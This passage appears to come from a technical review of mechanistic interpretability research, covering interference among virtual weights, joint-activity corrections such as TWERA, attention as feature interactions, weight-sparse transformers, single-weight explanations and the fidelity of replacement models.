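Olah and colleagues discuss two ways to define interference. One is to compare each weight with an ideal weight, roughly what training would produce if every feature had its own dimension. The other is to remove the weight and check whether the model's loss rises. Both take too much computation for large dictionaries, since 10 million features form $10^{14}$ ordered pairs.

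The note also questions the assumption behind learned factorizations that a model's weights are a sum of parts with separate functions. Suppose a model stores two features at opposite ends of one dimension and has to double each of them. A single weight of 2 doubles both, but adding a separate weight of 2 for each feature would give 4. One could count the shared weight as a single component, but this becomes less natural when features overlap only partly and share only part of a weight.

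### Correcting for joint activity

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) found the same problem in an 18-layer language model. The paper used cross-layer transcoders, whose features write to the outputs of several MLPs, so $w_i$ in the virtual weight becomes the sum of all the vectors a feature writes before the reading feature's layer. For a feature that promotes names of games, many of the largest incoming and outgoing virtual weights connected it to features with no clear relation to games.

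They then took 1,000 features and searched about 150 million tokens for cases where both features in a connection were active. Even among positive weights above the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion joined features that were never active together. This suggests interference, although some rare text might still use such a connection. The test is less informative for negative weights, because a strong negative connection can itself prevent the two features from being active together.

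To correct for this, they multiply the virtual weight by a measure of joint activity. The simpler version, which Dunefsky and colleagues also computed, is the expected residual attribution (ERA). The second version also gives more weight to tokens where the reading feature is strongly active (TWERA):

$$\mathrm{ERA}_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}(a_j>0)\,a_i\big]\,V_{ij}, \qquad \mathrm{TWERA}_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\,V_{ij}.$$

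Cao and colleagues' interaction score for weight subcomponents follows the same idea. Sorting the game feature's connections by TWERA made many more of them interpretable, but the correction has a drawback. Suppose, for example, that the reader feature has the same activation whenever it is active. TWERA is then the virtual weight times the writer feature's average activation on the tokens where the reader is active.

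| Writer | Virtual weight | Average activation when the reader is active | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never active with the reader | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Often active with the reader | 0.10 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| Strongly active on every token | 0.01 | 30 | 0.30 |
| Switches the reader off | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |

The correction removes the accidental connection in the first row. But it ranks the third writer above the second, although the third writer's weight of 0.01 is well within the range of chance. It also misses the fourth writer, which keeps the reader inactive. Ameisen and colleagues report both problems. Many connections with tiny virtual weights got high TWERA scores, so the ranking depends heavily on which features occur together. The ranking also depends on the text used to measure activity, so it is not a property of the weights alone.

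Another solution is to study only the features active in a narrow domain. Ameisen and colleagues ran 10,000 addition prompts with numbers from 0 to 99 and kept the features active on at least ten prompts. Most of the raw virtual weights between these features made sense without any correction for joint activity.

In the weights, features for each number connected to lookup features, such as one for a 6 and a 9 in the ones place, which connected to features for sums ending in 5. The intermediate step is necessary because no feature can detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers. A feature's input is a sum of one contribution from each number, so its input for 1+4 plus its input for 2+3 equals its input for 1+3 plus its input for 2+4. A feature that is active for both 1+4 and 2+3 must therefore also be active for at least one of 1+3 and 2+4.

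### Interference in a trained model

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) measured how virtual weights affect the loss of a one-layer transformer. The model has 2.9 million parameters and no normalization. About 331 million virtual weights connect its tokens, positions, transcoder features and output logits.

The model correctly completes "ACETYLCHOLIN" with "E". Yet the largest direct connection from the token "IN" to the output promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Other paths normally outweigh this connection, but whenever it does affect the prediction, it makes the prediction worse.

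To find such weights, Turner and colleagues measure how much each weight changes the predictions, which they call its effectiveness, and whether removing it raises the loss, which they call its helpfulness. For a weight $V$ that leads directly to a token's logit, effectiveness is

$$\tfrac12 V^2\;\mathbb{E}\big[s^2\,p(1-p)\big],$$

where $s$ is the source's activation and $p$ the probability the model gives the token. A weight of 3 toward a token with a probability of one in a million scores about 18,000 times lower than a weight of 1 from the same source toward a token with a probability of 20%. For "IN", sorting by effectiveness instead of size removes "utions" from the top and puts "E" in second place, behind "T".

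Some large weights are helpful rather than accidental. For example, the largest weights from a feature for Chinese text were to the bytes that begin Chinese characters. Only the most effective weights are consistently helpful, while those of moderate effectiveness are a mix of helpful and harmful.

A connection can also look important even when another route cancels its effect. One feature is active mainly on line breaks in code, but its largest positive weights come from the position vectors. Position information also reaches the feature through attention, with nearly the opposite effect, so the two routes together add almost a constant. The useful weights are the negative ones from other whitespace tokens, which keep the feature from responding to those tokens.

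Removing the least effective 70% of all virtual weights raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. But a readable description would need far fewer weights. From a sample of 7,765 weights, Turner and colleagues estimate that keeping 90% of the total helpful effect would take 2.4% of the weights, or about 8 million, nearly three times the model's parameter count. Interference is therefore only part of the difficulty, and they suspect that a better set of features would help more than a better filter.

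### Attention as pairs of features

The same approach works for attention scores, which depend on two stream vectors. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, write each stream vector as a sum of sparse autoencoder features with decoder vectors $f_c$. Leaving out the biases and the part the features don't reconstruct, the score is

$$\sum_{c,c'} a_c(i)\,a_{c'}(j)\;f_c^\top W_{QK}\,f_{c'}.$$

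The last factor depends only on the weights, but a prompt determines which pairs count, so interference between inactive features does no harm.

When Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, was asked whether a banana is yellow, some heads attended from "yellow" to "banana" because the two features had a positive interaction, and their output supported "Yes". Other heads had the reverse preference and attended to "banana" when the prompt said "red". Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of this second group changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The model did not seem to recall the banana's colour first and then compare it with the colour in the prompt. The first group's QK matrices had mostly positive eigenvalues and the second group's had mostly negative ones, so the two groups can be told apart without using features.

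Kamath and colleagues explain the attention score but not how positions compete in the softmax. They also use autoencoders instead of transcoders at every layer to identify which heads carry a connection, so their account of the MLPs holds only near the current input.

Features replace what passes through a head, but the head may still combine several jobs. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains a replacement for the whole attention layer, made of small heads that each read one value direction and write one output direction. In each layer of Pythia-160M, about 6,000 small heads replace the 12 original ones, and only the 64 most active write at each token.

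About a quarter of the units spread over several of the original heads. For example, one unit that performs induction for the word "you" draws almost equally on heads 5.0 and 5.7. In Llama-3.1-8B, three units together identify the first number in "36+62=". One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to those ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to those ending in 6, 7 or 8, so only 36 fits all three. In the version presented at ICLR 2026, He and colleagues also describe induction units that work on characters.

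The query and key weights are less finely divided than the value and output weights. Giving the units fewer query and key dimensions made the replacement much less accurate, so groups of 64 units in Pythia share full-sized query and key weights. He and colleagues also tried to find units connected through queries or keys, as in an induction circuit, but their early attempts failed. Their units have simple values and outputs, but have not yet made composition between layers easier to find.

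### Training models with few connections

Another approach is to train a model with few connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2-style models on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest entries of every weight matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

Each neuron therefore reads from and writes to only a few coordinates of the residual stream. Unlike in an ordinary model, individual coordinates can stand for concepts, and each entry of a weight matrix can be read directly as a connection.

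The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quote to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, meaning the smallest set of units that reached a loss of 0.15 when all other units were fixed at their average values. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same loss on general code. Removing a circuit from the model severely damaged performance on its task.

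The quote circuit has only 12 nodes and 9 connections. Two neurons in the first MLP respond to the opening quote. One is positive for both kinds of quote, and the other is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. A head in layer 10 uses the first neuron as its key and the second as its value, so it finds the opening quote and copies its type. The two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 connections in the whole model, including the circuit's 9.

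A second circuit decides whether to close a flat or a nested list. One head averages an open-bracket signal over the text so far, and a later head checks whether the average exceeds a threshold. This suggests that a long list should lower the average and cause mistakes. Gao and colleagues confirmed this in the full sparse model, and long lists also caused mistakes in ordinary models of similar ability. They chose the circuits they examined by hand because these seemed simple, and each took roughly a day of work.

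### Can a single weight be explained?

Small circuits explain weights only on chosen tasks. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether a single MLP weight has a simple role across all of a model's text. They removed one weight, found the tokens where the predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule for where the weight matters.

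To test a rule, they restored the removed weight only where the rule applied, then only where it did not. For example, suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. If restoring it where the rule applies leaves a rise of 0.0002, the rule recovers 80% of the effect. If restoring it everywhere else leaves a rise of 0.0009, the other tokens recover 10%. A rule passes if it recovers at least 75% of the effect, the other tokens recover at most 25%, and the rule covers no more than half of all tokens. The last column below counts only weights whose rules reliably passed on ten further samples of text.

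| Model | Same text | New text | Reliable on new text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse code model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model of simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense model of simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two story models give the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and training text. About a quarter of the sparse models' most important weights had reliable rules. But most nonzero weights had none, and a rule for when a weight matters doesn't explain what the weight does in those cases. A weight with several distinct uses would also fail the test, even if each use were easy to describe.

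### The original model or a substitute

Dictionaries let researchers study an existing model, but the weights between dictionary features belong to a replacement model. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs of the 18-layer model with their largest dictionary, the resulting model agreed with the original on the most likely next token for only half of the test prompts. To study a single prompt, they add a fixed error term for the part of the MLP outputs that the dictionary fails to reproduce. This makes the model's outputs match the original's exactly but leaves that part unexplained.

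A replacement model can match the original model's output exactly and still use a different mechanism. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a cross-layer transcoder attributes the computation to Copenhagen features in the first layer, while transcoders fitted to each layer separately show Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other over many layers. If the original model does this too, the cross-layer transcoder fails to show it. When the researchers perturbed the replacement and original models in the same way, the effects were similar one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but diverged over further layers.

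The connections in a weight-sparse model are part of the model that produces the output, but nobody would use such a model except to study it. According to Yan and colleagues, it needs 100 to 1,000 times more compute than an ordinary model of the same ability. Gao and colleagues have not been able to scale these models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable, and they think such models are unlikely ever to match the best ordinary ones.

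To connect the two routes, they also trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with maps called bridges that translate between the two models' activations before every attention layer and MLP. The results are preliminary, and the sparse model is then a replacement, like a transcoder, and needs the same checks. Pruning can also mislead within a sparse model. Turner and colleagues cite a replication by Drori in which the extracted circuits were small and interpretable but could differ from what the model computed.
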